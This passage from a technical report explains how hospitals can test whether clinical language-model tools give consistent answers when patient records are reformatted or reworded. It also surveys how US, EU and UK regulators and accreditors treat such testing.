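The test should cover the formats the tool will receive in practice and any the hospital is considering. A medication tool might receive JSON from the live record, a table from the reporting database, a typed list from another hospital and a patient's own account. The team should look at real prompts, because the serializer's output may differ from its documentation. It also helps to include versions that change only one feature, such as the order of the drugs.

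The patients should come from the hospital's own records, since abbreviations, drug names and gaps in the data vary between hospitals. Nguyen and colleagues sampled patients by age and gender, but for a medication tool, more useful groups would be patients with many drugs, recently stopped drugs, doses that change from week to week, or high-risk drugs such as insulin and warfarin (a blood thinner).

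A random sample contains few such patients. If 2% of patients take warfarin, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. The team can add more, but the overall result will then no longer describe ordinary use. Suppose that half of the sample is complex, while complex patients make up only 20% of the tool's use. If answers change for 2% of routine patients and 8% of complex ones, the rate in the sample is 5%, but the rate in ordinary use is

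0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%

The team should report the rate for each group as well as this weighted average.

### Checking structured forms

Ordinary code can write the JSON, table and sentence versions of a record from the same fields. A second program then converts each version back into fields and checks the drug, dose, unit, frequency, status and date against the source record. If the table lists spironolactone without a status, the check fails before the record reaches the model. The check takes almost no computing time, so it can cover every patient.

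A different programmer should write the second program. If one person writes both and forgets that a prescription can be "on hold", both programs may ignore that status, and the comparison will still succeed. The second program should also compare against the original record, because an intermediate file may already have lost data.

A successful comparison doesn't prove that the text is clear. A program that knows the column order can recover the fields from a row of bare numbers, but a reader may not be able to. A clinician should read perhaps 20 examples of each form and write down what they would conclude about the patient.

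Facts extracted from free text also need to be checked against the original note. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to extract vital signs from notes, and repeated the extraction until each extracted phrase appeared word for word in the note. This check catches invented values, but not real values with the wrong label.

### Checking reworded prose

Code can't reliably convert prose back into fields. A common alternative is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Two texts are equivalent if each follows from the other.

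Checking only that the rewrite follows from the original would miss omissions. For example, "spironolactone, stopped" follows from "spironolactone 25 mg, stopped on 2 March" but leaves out the dose and the date. Checking that the original also follows from the rewrite would catch this.

In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner (2020) used this method to check descriptions that software had written from data. They turned each data field into a simple sentence. A description had left out a fact if any of these sentences didn't follow from it, and had added one if the description didn't follow from all the sentences together.

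The method agreed with a script written for the task on over 90% of restaurant descriptions, and with human ratings on over 75% of texts about a wider range of subjects. It did worse on restaurant descriptions written by people, with 70% accuracy, and caught only 62.5% of the faulty texts. Rewrites of clinical notes and patients' messages may be more like these harder, human-written descriptions.

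Alkaeed and colleagues used three entailment models, including the one Dušek and Kasner used. A rewrite passed if at least two models gave entailment a probability of 0.85 or more in both directions. Of the 2,000 rewrites, 1,776 passed. Two language models and a clinician then separately reviewed the rewrites that passed, and the clinician rejected 15 (0.8%).

Few bad rewrites seem to have passed the entailment check, although this depends on one clinician's judgment. The clinician didn't review the 224 rewrites that failed, so nobody knows how many were good. If the check tends to reject heavy rewording, the test will lose the rewrites most likely to change a model's answer.

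Alkaeed and colleagues also told the rewriting model to leave a question unchanged if it couldn't make the requested change safely, and had it try again when a rewrite was identical to the original. The flip rate should exclude any rewrites that are still identical, because they don't test sensitivity to wording and will lower the rate.

Entailment models can also reject correct rewrites that involve numbers. In *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), a language model that checked statements about clinical trials often rejected correct conversions, such as 9 months to about 39 weeks. Separate code should therefore compare the numbers and units.

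Even a few bad rewrites can distort the result. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rewrites change the meaning and the check catches 62.5% of them, leaving about 19. If the clinical model changes its answer on 2% of the 950 good rewrites, that gives 19 flips. If it also correctly changes its answer on each bad rewrite the check missed, the test will count about 38 flips, and half will be false alarms.

Cho and colleagues reviewed more than 900 failed tests by hand and judged that 62% were real faults and the rest were false alarms. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad rewrite, such as a simulated misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul".

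Clinicians should check every rewrite that changed the model's answer. They may judge these rewrites more harshly if they know the answer changed, so the team should mix in some that didn't change it and hide which are which.

### Why similarity scores miss negation

Many tools use a check that takes less work. They turn each text into an embedding (a list of numbers) and calculate the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. If the score is above a threshold, the tool treats the texts as equivalent.

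The similarity score depends heavily on shared words, so a sentence reversed by adding "not" can score higher than a faithful paraphrase that replaces most of the words. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" can get a high similarity score. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a sentence gave a score of 0.98, while a harmless rewording gave 0.96.

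Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working system that compared rewritten instructions with the originals and raised an alarm if the similarity fell below 0.60. The system missed all 56 changes that altered the meaning. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", and that pair scored 0.96.

A higher threshold wouldn't have solved the problem, because the harmful changes scored between 0.83 and almost 1 and the harmless rewrites between 0.87 and 0.99. The scores were particularly poor at detecting changed quantities and units, a serious weakness for a test involving drug doses. Frias's test sets were small, and some other embedding models did better when the harmful and harmless rewrites shared the same number of words with the original.

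Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, found the same pattern with six older models. Each model gave 13 negated sentence pairs a higher average similarity score than 11 pairs that experts had rated as very close in meaning.

Replacing the similarity score with an entailment model may not be enough. The one Frias tried had an AUROC of 0.83 on one set of texts but only 0.53, close to guessing, on texts written separately. Language models used to judge similarity can also score it too high, as Llama 3.1 tended to do in *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) for radiology reports that differed by one negation.

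Before relying on any automatic check, a hospital should test it on pairs of its own texts, some of them with planted errors in negation, dose, unit and date. The hospital can then estimate how many errors of each kind the check misses.

### Running the forms and scoring the answers

Each form should go through the whole tool, including the standing instructions and any step that splits a long record. All runs should use the same model version, and the forms should be run in mixed order so that a temporary problem with the service doesn't affect only one of them.

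Three to five runs of each form are a reasonable start. Repeats are needed even when random word choice is turned off. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that differences in hardware and software can still produce different outputs from identical prompts.

Scoring should compare clinical content, not exact words. For a medication list, code can convert "lisinopril 10 mg daily" and "Lisinopril 10 MG Oral Tablet, once a day" into the same drug, dose and number of doses a day. This avoids the problem with Pator's timeline format, where extra codes after the drug names probably made correct lists count as wrong. The software should separately record outputs it can't read, because a formatting failure needs a different fix from a missing drug.

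Free-text summaries are harder to compare. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a method that splits a summary into individual facts. The method uses similarity only to find the closest match for each fact in the patient's record, then checks separately whether one of the two is negated. A hospital could use the same method to compare two summaries of the same patient.

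*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a published tool that automates much of the process. The tool offers 36 kinds of change, generates the rewrites, runs the model and reports the pairs that fail. Between 0% and 70% of the reported failures were false alarms, depending on the change and the task.

Its default settings aren't suitable for clinical use. It treats two texts as equivalent if their similarity is at least 0.8, so it can miss a negation. It also allows a difference of 0.1 between numbers, so it could treat 0.025 mg and 0.05 mg of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, as the same dose. By default, it sends the test inputs to OpenAI's service, so a hospital without an agreement that covers such use would have to change this setting before using patient data.

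### Separating a format effect from chance

The basic comparison puts each patient's two answers side by side. Suppose a team tests 300 patients' records as JSON and as a table. Twelve answers go from right to wrong, and three go from wrong to right. If both formats were equally accurate, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would be

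2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.035

The numbers in brackets count the ways zero, one, two or three of the 15 changes can go in the less common direction. A chance of 3.5% is fairly good evidence that the table is worse. This calculation, McNemar's test, ignores patients whose answers were right in both formats or wrong in both, because they give no evidence that either format is better.

If 12 answers change from right to wrong and 12 change from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, so the team should report the number of changed answers as well as the test result.

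Some of those changes might have happened with identical inputs. Let a be the probability of a correct answer for one patient with JSON, and b the probability with the table. The probability that one format gives a right answer and the other a wrong one is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

For two runs of the same format, the probability is 2a(1 − a) with JSON and 2b(1 − b) with the table. Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between formats leaves

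(a − b)²

If the answer is right in 95% of runs with JSON and 80% with the table, a JSON run and a table run disagree 23% of the time. Two runs in the same format disagree almost as often, 20.75% of the time on average. The difference is only 2.25 points, even though accuracy is 15 points lower with the table. The team should also report the share of correct runs in each format, because the difference in disagreement alone understates the effect.

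Repeated runs can't show whether a rewrite was valid. Cho and colleagues reran every failed test until each had ten results. Only 28% failed all ten times, so many failures were partly due to chance. Among the failures they had reviewed by hand, 46% of those caused by bad rewrites recurred in every run, compared with 21% of the real faults. Bad rewrites should fail more consistently, because a model should keep giving a different answer if the meaning has changed.

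### How many patients to test

If no answer changes, the true flip rate may still be above zero. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no changes in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same rule for side effects that didn't occur in a drug trial.

| Patients tested, with no changed answers | 95% upper limit on the flip rate |
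|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At ChatEHR's volume, a rate of 1% would mean about 85 changed answers a month. The limit is also much higher for small groups. If 30 of the 300 patients are on dialysis, the flip rate for dialysis patients could still be almost 10%.

These limits hold only if the cases are independent, and rewrites of the same patient's record aren't. Ten rewrites for each of 30 patients give 300 comparisons, but one confusing drug entry could affect the answers to all ten of a patient's rewrites. If no answers change, the data can't show how closely the results are linked. The safe choice is to count 30 patients, which gives a limit of almost 10% instead of 1%. For the same number of model runs, a hospital usually learns more by adding patients than by adding rewrites.

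When some answers change, the team can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole patients, keeping each patient's forms and runs together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for such calculations and cites evidence that the correct margin of error can be more than three times the usual one when a test includes repeated answers to the same question.

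A team should report worst-case instability together with the number of rewrites per patient, which can raise it considerably. Suppose that every original answer is right and 5% of the answers to rewrites are wrong. If the errors are independent, the share of patients with at least one wrong answer among k rewrites is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

The errors could also be concentrated in a few patients. Suppose that 10% of patients get a wrong answer to half of their rewrites, and the rest never do. The average is still 5%, but the share of patients with at least one wrong answer is

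0.10 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ)

| Rewrites per patient | Independent errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 9% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |

In Alkaeed and colleagues' results, flips seem to be concentrated in certain questions. Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 7%, with about nine rewrites per question. If the flips were independent, they would have affected about 47% of the questions, but worst-case instability was only 20%. Instability excludes flips between two wrong answers, but the model answered 80% of the original questions correctly, so this exclusion probably explains only part of the gap.

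If errors are concentrated, the team should look for what the affected patients have in common.

### Tests in which the answer must change

A tool that always answers "lisinopril" will pass every invariance test. The team therefore also needs directional tests, which change a clinical fact and check that the answer changes correctly.

*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), a competition for software that checks statements about clinical trials, used both kinds of test. Some edits kept a statement's meaning, and the "consistency" score measured whether systems kept their answers. Other edits changed the meaning, for example by contradicting a number, and the "faithfulness" score measured whether systems changed their answers. According to *DKE-Research at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), the faithfulness score covered only statements that a system had judged correctly before the edit.

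The competition had only two possible answers, so if a model answered correctly before an edit that changed the meaning, any change in its answer afterward was correct. A medication list can change in many wrong ways, so each test should specify the right result. For example, if the record's dose of lisinopril rises from 10 mg to 100 mg and the model drops lisinopril from the list, the answer has changed but is wrong.

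| Change to the record | Correct change to the medication list |
|---|---|
| Lisinopril 10 mg becomes 100 mg | The dose becomes 100 mg, preferably with a warning |
| Spironolactone changes from stopped to active | Spironolactone appears |
| "Taking amlodipine" becomes "not taking amlodipine" | Amlodipine disappears |
| Levothyroxine 50 micrograms becomes 50 mg | The unit becomes mg, preferably with a warning |

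A daily dose of 100 mg is above the usual maximum for lisinopril. A model might write 10 mg instead because that dose is far more common in its training data. The clinician would then see a plausible list with no sign of the error in the record. The team should run these tests in every format, since a model could detect a changed status in JSON but miss it in a table.

Directional tests also work for risk scores. For example, Wu, E and Chen (2026) propose in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* that a patient's predicted risk of death shouldn't fall when lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, rises above 4 mmol/L. They link their rules to published guidelines or expert consensus and plan to revise or remove any rule that fewer than 80% of the reviewing physicians accept.

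Their pilot study shows why that review is necessary. One of its rules requires a heart disease prediction to stay the same when the patient's sex is changed, even though sex affects the risk.

Wu and colleagues also planted a fault by putting a minus sign in front of every blood pressure value. This changed the models' AUROC by at most 0.007. Wu and colleagues report that their test detected the fault, but the detection came from a filter that rejected all the negative values as impossible, which left no cases for testing the blood pressure rule. A hospital could catch such faults with a simple range check.

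Planting faults is also a good way to check the test itself. For example, the team can temporarily make the serializer drop the status field and see whether the test detects the fault. The team can also run the tool twice on identical inputs, where any apparent format effect must be a false alarm.

### Setting tolerances

We know of no agreed clinical limit for an acceptable flip rate. Wu and colleagues allow a predicted risk to move by up to 0.05 after a change that shouldn't matter, but they give no clinical reason for that figure. For a patient near a treatment threshold, a shift of 0.05 could decide whether they get the treatment.

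A hospital has to choose its own limits on how much the model's answers may change, preferably before anyone sees the results. It should set separate limits for different levels of severity, so that a missing skin cream doesn't count the same as a missing dose of insulin. Otherwise, many harmless changes could hide a few dangerous ones.

One way to choose the number of test patients is to start from the number of errors the hospital will accept. Suppose its tool produces 2,000 medication lists a month, and the hospital will accept at most one dangerous change a month before clinicians review the lists. The tolerance is 1/2,000, or 0.05%. To show that the true rate is below this limit, the hospital would need to test about 6,000 patients (3/0.0005) and find no dangerous changes.

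Software can score that many lists if the correct answers are in the record, but a test that relies on clinicians' judgment has to be much smaller. The hospital needs other protection against such serious errors. It could compare every list with the active prescriptions in the record and block any list that doesn't match.

For less serious changes, a tolerance of 1% or 2% might be reasonable. Whatever the tolerance, the upper end of the confidence interval has to be below it, not just the measured rate. A small test can easily miss a large difference, so finding no statistically significant difference between two forms isn't enough.

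### A complete example

Suppose a hospital's tool reads patient data as JSON and lists each patient's current drugs, doses and frequencies, and the hospital wants to switch the input to a table. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The team selects 150 routine patients and 150 complex ones, who have at least ten active drugs, a recently stopped drug or a high-risk drug. Complex patients account for 20% of the tool's use. The hospital will accept at most one dangerous change among the 2,000 lists the tool produces each month.

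One program writes each record as JSON, as the planned table, and as the same table with the status column moved from last to first. A second program converts all 900 texts back into fields and finds eight patients whose tables lack a frequency because the original field contained free text, such as "every other day". The team fixes the first program and repeats the check, and every patient passes.

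The team runs each text five times, for a total of 4,500 runs. A pharmacist has confirmed the correct lists in advance. Clinicians find two false alarms, in which the scoring software had treated a brand name and a generic name as different drugs. After the team corrects this, the first run of JSON and the planned table gives these results:

| | Routine patients | Complex patients |
|---|---|---|
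| Right with both | 144 | 121 |
| Right with JSON, wrong with table | 1 | 14 |
| Wrong with JSON, right with table | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong with both | 4 | 11 |

Accuracy for routine patients is 97% in both formats, but for complex patients it falls from 90% with JSON to 83% with the table. Of the 18 complex patients whose list was correct in only one format, 14 had a correct list with JSON and 4 with the table. If the formats were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time (McNemar's test). The correctness of the list changes for 12% of complex patients between formats, compared with 5% between two runs of the same format, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

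Three of the 15 patients with wrong lists in both formats have different errors in each. Including these, the team has 23 changed lists to review. Clinicians who don't know which format produced which list grade four changes as dangerous, nine as needing correction but unlikely to cause harm, and ten as minor. In all four dangerous cases, the table produced the worse list. Three of these lists include a stopped drug, and one leaves out insulin.

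All four dangerous changes affected complex patients, a rate of 2.7% in that group. In ordinary use, the overall rate would be about 0.5% (0.2 × 2.7%), or 11 lists a month. The limit is one, so the hospital doesn't switch to the planned table.

The table with the status in the first column produced none of the three errors involving stopped drugs. The team adopts that layout and adds code that compares each finished list with the active prescriptions. It then repeats the test on 300 new patients, because the first group influenced the redesign and may make it look better than it is.

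In the directional tests, the team raises one dose tenfold in each record. For five patients, the model lists the usual dose instead of the one in the record. It makes the same mistake with JSON and both tables, so the invariance test couldn't have found it. The team extends the new code to compare doses as well as drug names.

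## What regulators and accreditors expect

None of the main rules and guidance documents in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom expressly requires an invariance test. Some imply one, because they call on developers to show that a product is robust or to retest it after a change. The strictest rules apply to medical devices, and much of the software that summarizes patient records for clinicians doesn't count as a device.

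### Which tools the FDA regulates

In 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA gives its current reading of that law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January 2026. Software is exempt if it meets four criteria, which the law firm Cooley sets out in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026):

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
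2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as lab results and drug lists.
3. It supports or advises health professionals, not patients.
4. It lets them review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A tool probably meets all four criteria if it answers a clinician's question about what could be raising a patient's potassium and shows the record entries behind its answer. A chatbot that gives the same answer to the patient fails the third criterion, even if it uses the same model and serializer.

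The FDA used to treat software that recommended a single diagnosis or treatment as a device. It will now ease enforcement for certain such tools that advise professionals, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A tool that recommends only one step, such as stopping lisinopril, may therefore reach a hospital without FDA review. Still, the revised guidance keeps many existing policies, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it isn't a fundamental deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

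The fourth criterion protects less against serializer faults than it seems to. If the tool shows the clinician the serializer's version of the record instead of the original, the clinician won't see a status that the serializer dropped.

### What the FDA expects of AI devices

For AI that does count as a device, the main document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025. It lists what the FDA recommends manufacturers submit about a device's inputs, data, validation and monitoring. An invariance test would fit well under validation. But the recommendations are nonbinding, and the draft is labeled "Not for Implementation". The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list", the lower-priority group in its guidance agenda.

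FDA has finalized its guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It lets a manufacturer describe future updates in its original application and make them later without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The plan has to describe the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their possible effects.

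A plan can cover changes to a device's inputs. A manufacturer that expects to replace JSON with a table could therefore specify the test and the pass mark in advance, which implicitly comes close to an invariance test. But the plan covers only the manufacturer's own changes, not a hospital's changes to the data it sends to the device, which the manufacturer may not know about.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee has also held two meetings on generative AI. The November 2024 meeting covered premarket evidence, risk management and postmarket monitoring, and the November 2025 meeting covered mental health devices. The committee only advises the agency, so neither meeting created a duty to test.

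### Certification and accreditation in the United States

Separate federal rules apply to companies that make EHR software. The federal health IT office (ONC) certifies this software, which lets it qualify for incentives in federal programs. In a final rule called HTI-1, ONC (2024) revised the certification criteria for decision support. A company that supplies a predictive tool as part of its certified software must give users a set of facts about the tool, often called a model card, including its input features, validation and measured performance. The company must also analyze the tool's risks, and robustness is one of the characteristics the analysis must cover. That implies varying the inputs, but the rule doesn't specify how much or in what way.

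The rule covers Epic's own predictive tools but not Scout or ChatEHR, which Duke and Stanford built themselves. HTI-5, which was still a proposed rule in August 2026, could end even this limited duty. It would remove 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* confirms that one revision would remove the model card requirements entirely. The related risk-management duties would go too, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, and the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility as a reason.

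Hospitals answer to accreditors, and the Joint Commission is the largest in the country. In September 2025, it published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as voluntary. Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development* reports that it calls for local validation and monitoring but lets each hospital interpret these flexibly.

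In June 2026, CHAI released more detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certification evaluates a hospital's governance, not individual AI products. A hospital could count an invariance test as part of its local validation, but it could probably earn the certificate without ever testing a model on reformatted records.

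### The European Union's rules

The clearest legal demand for robustness is in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which doesn't apply yet. High-risk AI systems will have to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They will also have to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that come from people, such as a patient's informal message, or from other systems, such as a serializer that reorders a drug list. A developer could hardly demonstrate such resilience without varying the inputs, so Article 15 implies an invariance test, though it sets no minimum number of cases or acceptable flip rate.

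These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so it includes Article 15, which is in section 2. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* lists medical devices among these products. The European Parliament attributes the delay to the need for standards and support measures.

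Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk only if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. A tool that only summarizes records for clinicians, and is neither a medical device nor a triage system, will usually fall outside Article 15.

The Act will also require hospitals to ensure that any input data they control for a high-risk system are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Lawyers may argue about whether this duty covers format, but it would be strange if a hospital could meet it with a serializer that leaves out which drugs a patient has stopped taking.

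The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. Repeatability mainly concerns whether the same input produces the same answer each time, while reliability could reasonably include whether equivalent inputs do, such as the same patient data in a different format. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions usually needs an outside assessment. Under certain conditions, a hospital that builds a device only for its own use is exempt from many of the regulation's requirements, but it must still meet the relevant ones on safety and performance.

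### Where the United Kingdom draws the line

The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, has been more specific about summaries. On 29 July, it published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which mainly covers software that records and summarizes consultations. One of its examples is a product that drafts a discharge summary, partly from the patient's electronic record, for a clinician to review and edit. The MHRA doesn't consider this product a medical device as long as it isn't meant to add new information that affects clinical decisions.

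A product becomes a device if it also suggests diagnoses. Marketing can make it a device too. The guidance describes two summary tools that work identically, but only one is a device, because its manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes. Both tools could use the same serializer and make the same mistakes.

The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected to this boundary. Suppliers previously had to register their products as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, to appear on the NHS's list of voice products. Other critics say the decision leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't learned to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. In *Ambient voice technology regulation*, the industry group techUK welcomed the clear boundary.

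The change removes less testing than the objections might suggest, because manufacturers of Class I software certify their own products and no outside body checks them first. But patients lose the protection of the manufacturer's legal duty to monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, which matters when a fault appears only after an interface update.

Which software counts as a medical device isn't entirely settled, even within the public sector. NHS England has developed Safe Summarisation, a tool that summarizes a patient's hospital notes for discharge letters, handovers and clinical coding. According to its account in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), NHS England intended to certify the tool as a Class I medical device. However, the tool resembles the MHRA's own example of a product that isn't a medical device.

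### NHS safety standards

In England, software for the NHS must meet safety standards whether or not it is a medical device. The law requires two of these, DCB0129 for developers and DCB0160 for the organizations that adopt their products, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. Developers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, as set out in NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. An adopting hospital must assess the risks of using the product in its own setting. It can demand the developer's safety case, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*.

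These are standards for managing risk, so they don't prescribe particular tests. If a hospital decides that showing a stopped drug as current is a hazard, it needs evidence that its safeguards work, and an invariance test could provide some of that evidence. NHS England is reviewing both standards, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* adds that hospitals should collect and analyze monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It warns that these products may struggle with abbreviations and complex clinical terms, but doesn't ask for tests that vary the abbreviations or terms used.

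### What the AI Airlock found

The most detailed regulatory work on testing language models comes from the AI Airlock, in which the MHRA works with developers to see how its rules apply to real products. Its second phase covered seven products and ended in March 2026.

One was TORTUS, which writes clinical notes from recorded consultations. Its developer tested two safeguards, first in a controlled setting and then in real use. The safeguard that removes invented content reduced the share of text that went beyond the product's intended purpose from 2.2% to 0.3% in the controlled test, and from 2.9% to 1.3% in real use. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) calls this safeguard consistently effective, but the reduction was 86% in the controlled test and only 55% in real use.

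The other safeguard blocks attempts to give the model improper instructions. It worked well against planted attempts but had no significant effect in real use, where clinicians rarely try this. The MHRA concludes that developers may optimize for conditions that seldom occur and miss the variation that does occur. An invariance test could have the same flaw if it used formats that no hospital sends.

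NHS England used the Airlock to work out how it would control changes to Safe Summarisation. One planned test would replace Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and run both on two weeks of synthetic clinical notes. The team would compare the distributions of several quality scores and expected no score to be significantly worse.

This is a sensible check on overall quality, but the score distributions can match even if many individual summaries have changed. One of the scores compares answers drawn from the notes with answers drawn from the summary using semantic similarity, which handles negation badly.

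The team noted that Claude Sonnet 3.7 might give more weight to quotes that appear late in a list, while the newer model should weigh them more evenly. It therefore recommended testing the new model on a long list of quotes. This would become an invariance test if the team shuffled the list and compared the summaries.

NHS England also found that existing guidance isn't specific enough about changes to prompts, data retrieval and the code that connects a system's steps. Changes to a serializer have the same problem. The MHRA says the same technical change can be significant in one product and minor in another, so it would be a mistake to classify every serializer update as minor.

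Draft UK regulations published in 2026 would let manufacturers plan changes in advance, much as the FDA does, but the provisions cover only devices that an outside body reviews. Safe Summarisation is a Class I device, so it couldn't use the mechanism that NHS England tested.

Broader reform may follow. A national commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government has not yet responded, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants manufacturers and hospitals to share responsibility for safe use, and thinks some self-certified products may need more oversight before hospitals use them.

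### International guidance and technical standards

The World Health Organization published guidance on regulating AI for health in 2023 and on large generative models in 2024. The guidance recommends validating models on data from outside the development process and independently auditing widely used models after release. These recommendations don't bind hospitals or vendors, but governments can adopt them.

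TRIPOD-LLM, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, is a checklist for reporting studies of language models in health care. It covers details such as the model version, the prompts and how the data were prepared. A study that follows it should make it easier to see which serialization the researchers used. But the checklist concerns reporting, so a paper can comply without having tested a second format.

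General software standards come closest to naming the test. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 report on testing AI systems, includes metamorphic testing among its methods. No law requires a hospital or vendor to follow the report, but a contract could.

The table shows the extent to which each document calls for invariance testing. "Implied" means that an invariance test would be a natural way to meet an expectation, though regulators don't have to require one.

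| Rule or guidance | Who has to follow it | Status | Invariance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Nobody; advice to manufacturers | Draft | Implied |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Nobody; advice to manufacturers | Final | Implied if the plan covers inputs |
| FDA decision support guidance | Nobody; interprets the law | Final | Not mentioned |
| HTI-1 certification rule | EHR developers | AI duties proposed for removal | Implied |
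| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Nobody | Voluntary | Left to the hospital |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Implied |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device manufacturers | In force | Implied |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Developers and adopters in England | In force, under review | Implied by the hazards |
| WHO guidance | Nobody | Published | Not mentioned |
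| TRIPOD-LLM | Researchers whose journals require it | Published | Not mentioned |

### Who tests the hospital's own serializer?

Suppose a hospital in England buys a tool that drafts discharge summaries. The vendor has tested it with FHIR JSON. Some patients' JSON is too long, so the hospital's own programmers write a serializer that produces a table. The tool only summarizes existing information for a clinician to review, and the MHRA doesn't regulate it as a device.

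The vendor must prepare a DCB0129 safety case for the product it supplies. The vendor tested the product with JSON, which provides little evidence about how it handles a table the vendor has never seen. The hospital must assess its own use of the product, including the table, under DCB0160.

According to NHS England's *DCB0129* page, the developers' standard covers organizations responsible for developing and maintaining health IT. A hospital that writes and maintains a serializer seems to fit this description, so it probably also has to prepare a safety case for the serializer.

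The hospital is therefore mainly responsible for testing. No rule requires it to run an invariance test, but it would struggle to defend its safety case without testing the complete path from record to summary. NHS England warns that an NHS trust's duty of care to its patients may be non-delegable, which means the trust can remain liable even if a supplier caused the error. The trust could still try to recover its costs from the supplier, but that would be difficult if the fault was in the trust's own code.

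In the United States, the same arrangement would leave a wider gap. If the tool meets the four criteria, the FDA doesn't regulate it. The law that sets those criteria also exempts software that converts the format of laboratory data without interpreting them, which describes part of a serializer's job. HTI-1 doesn't cover software the hospital wrote, and the Joint Commission's certification is voluntary. No federal rule would specifically require anyone to test the table. The hospital could still face a malpractice claim if a patient came to harm, and a court might ask whether a careful hospital would have tested its own software first.

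In the EU, the rules for a summary tool depend on whether it is a medical device. If it isn't, the Medical Device Regulation won't apply, and Article 15 of the AI Act usually won't either. If it is a high-risk device, the vendor will have to show that it is robust, and the hospital will be responsible for the input data it controls. A hospital that substantially modifies such a system can take on the provider's legal duties, so from August 2028 it should get legal advice before replacing a vendor's serializer (the code that converts patient records to text).

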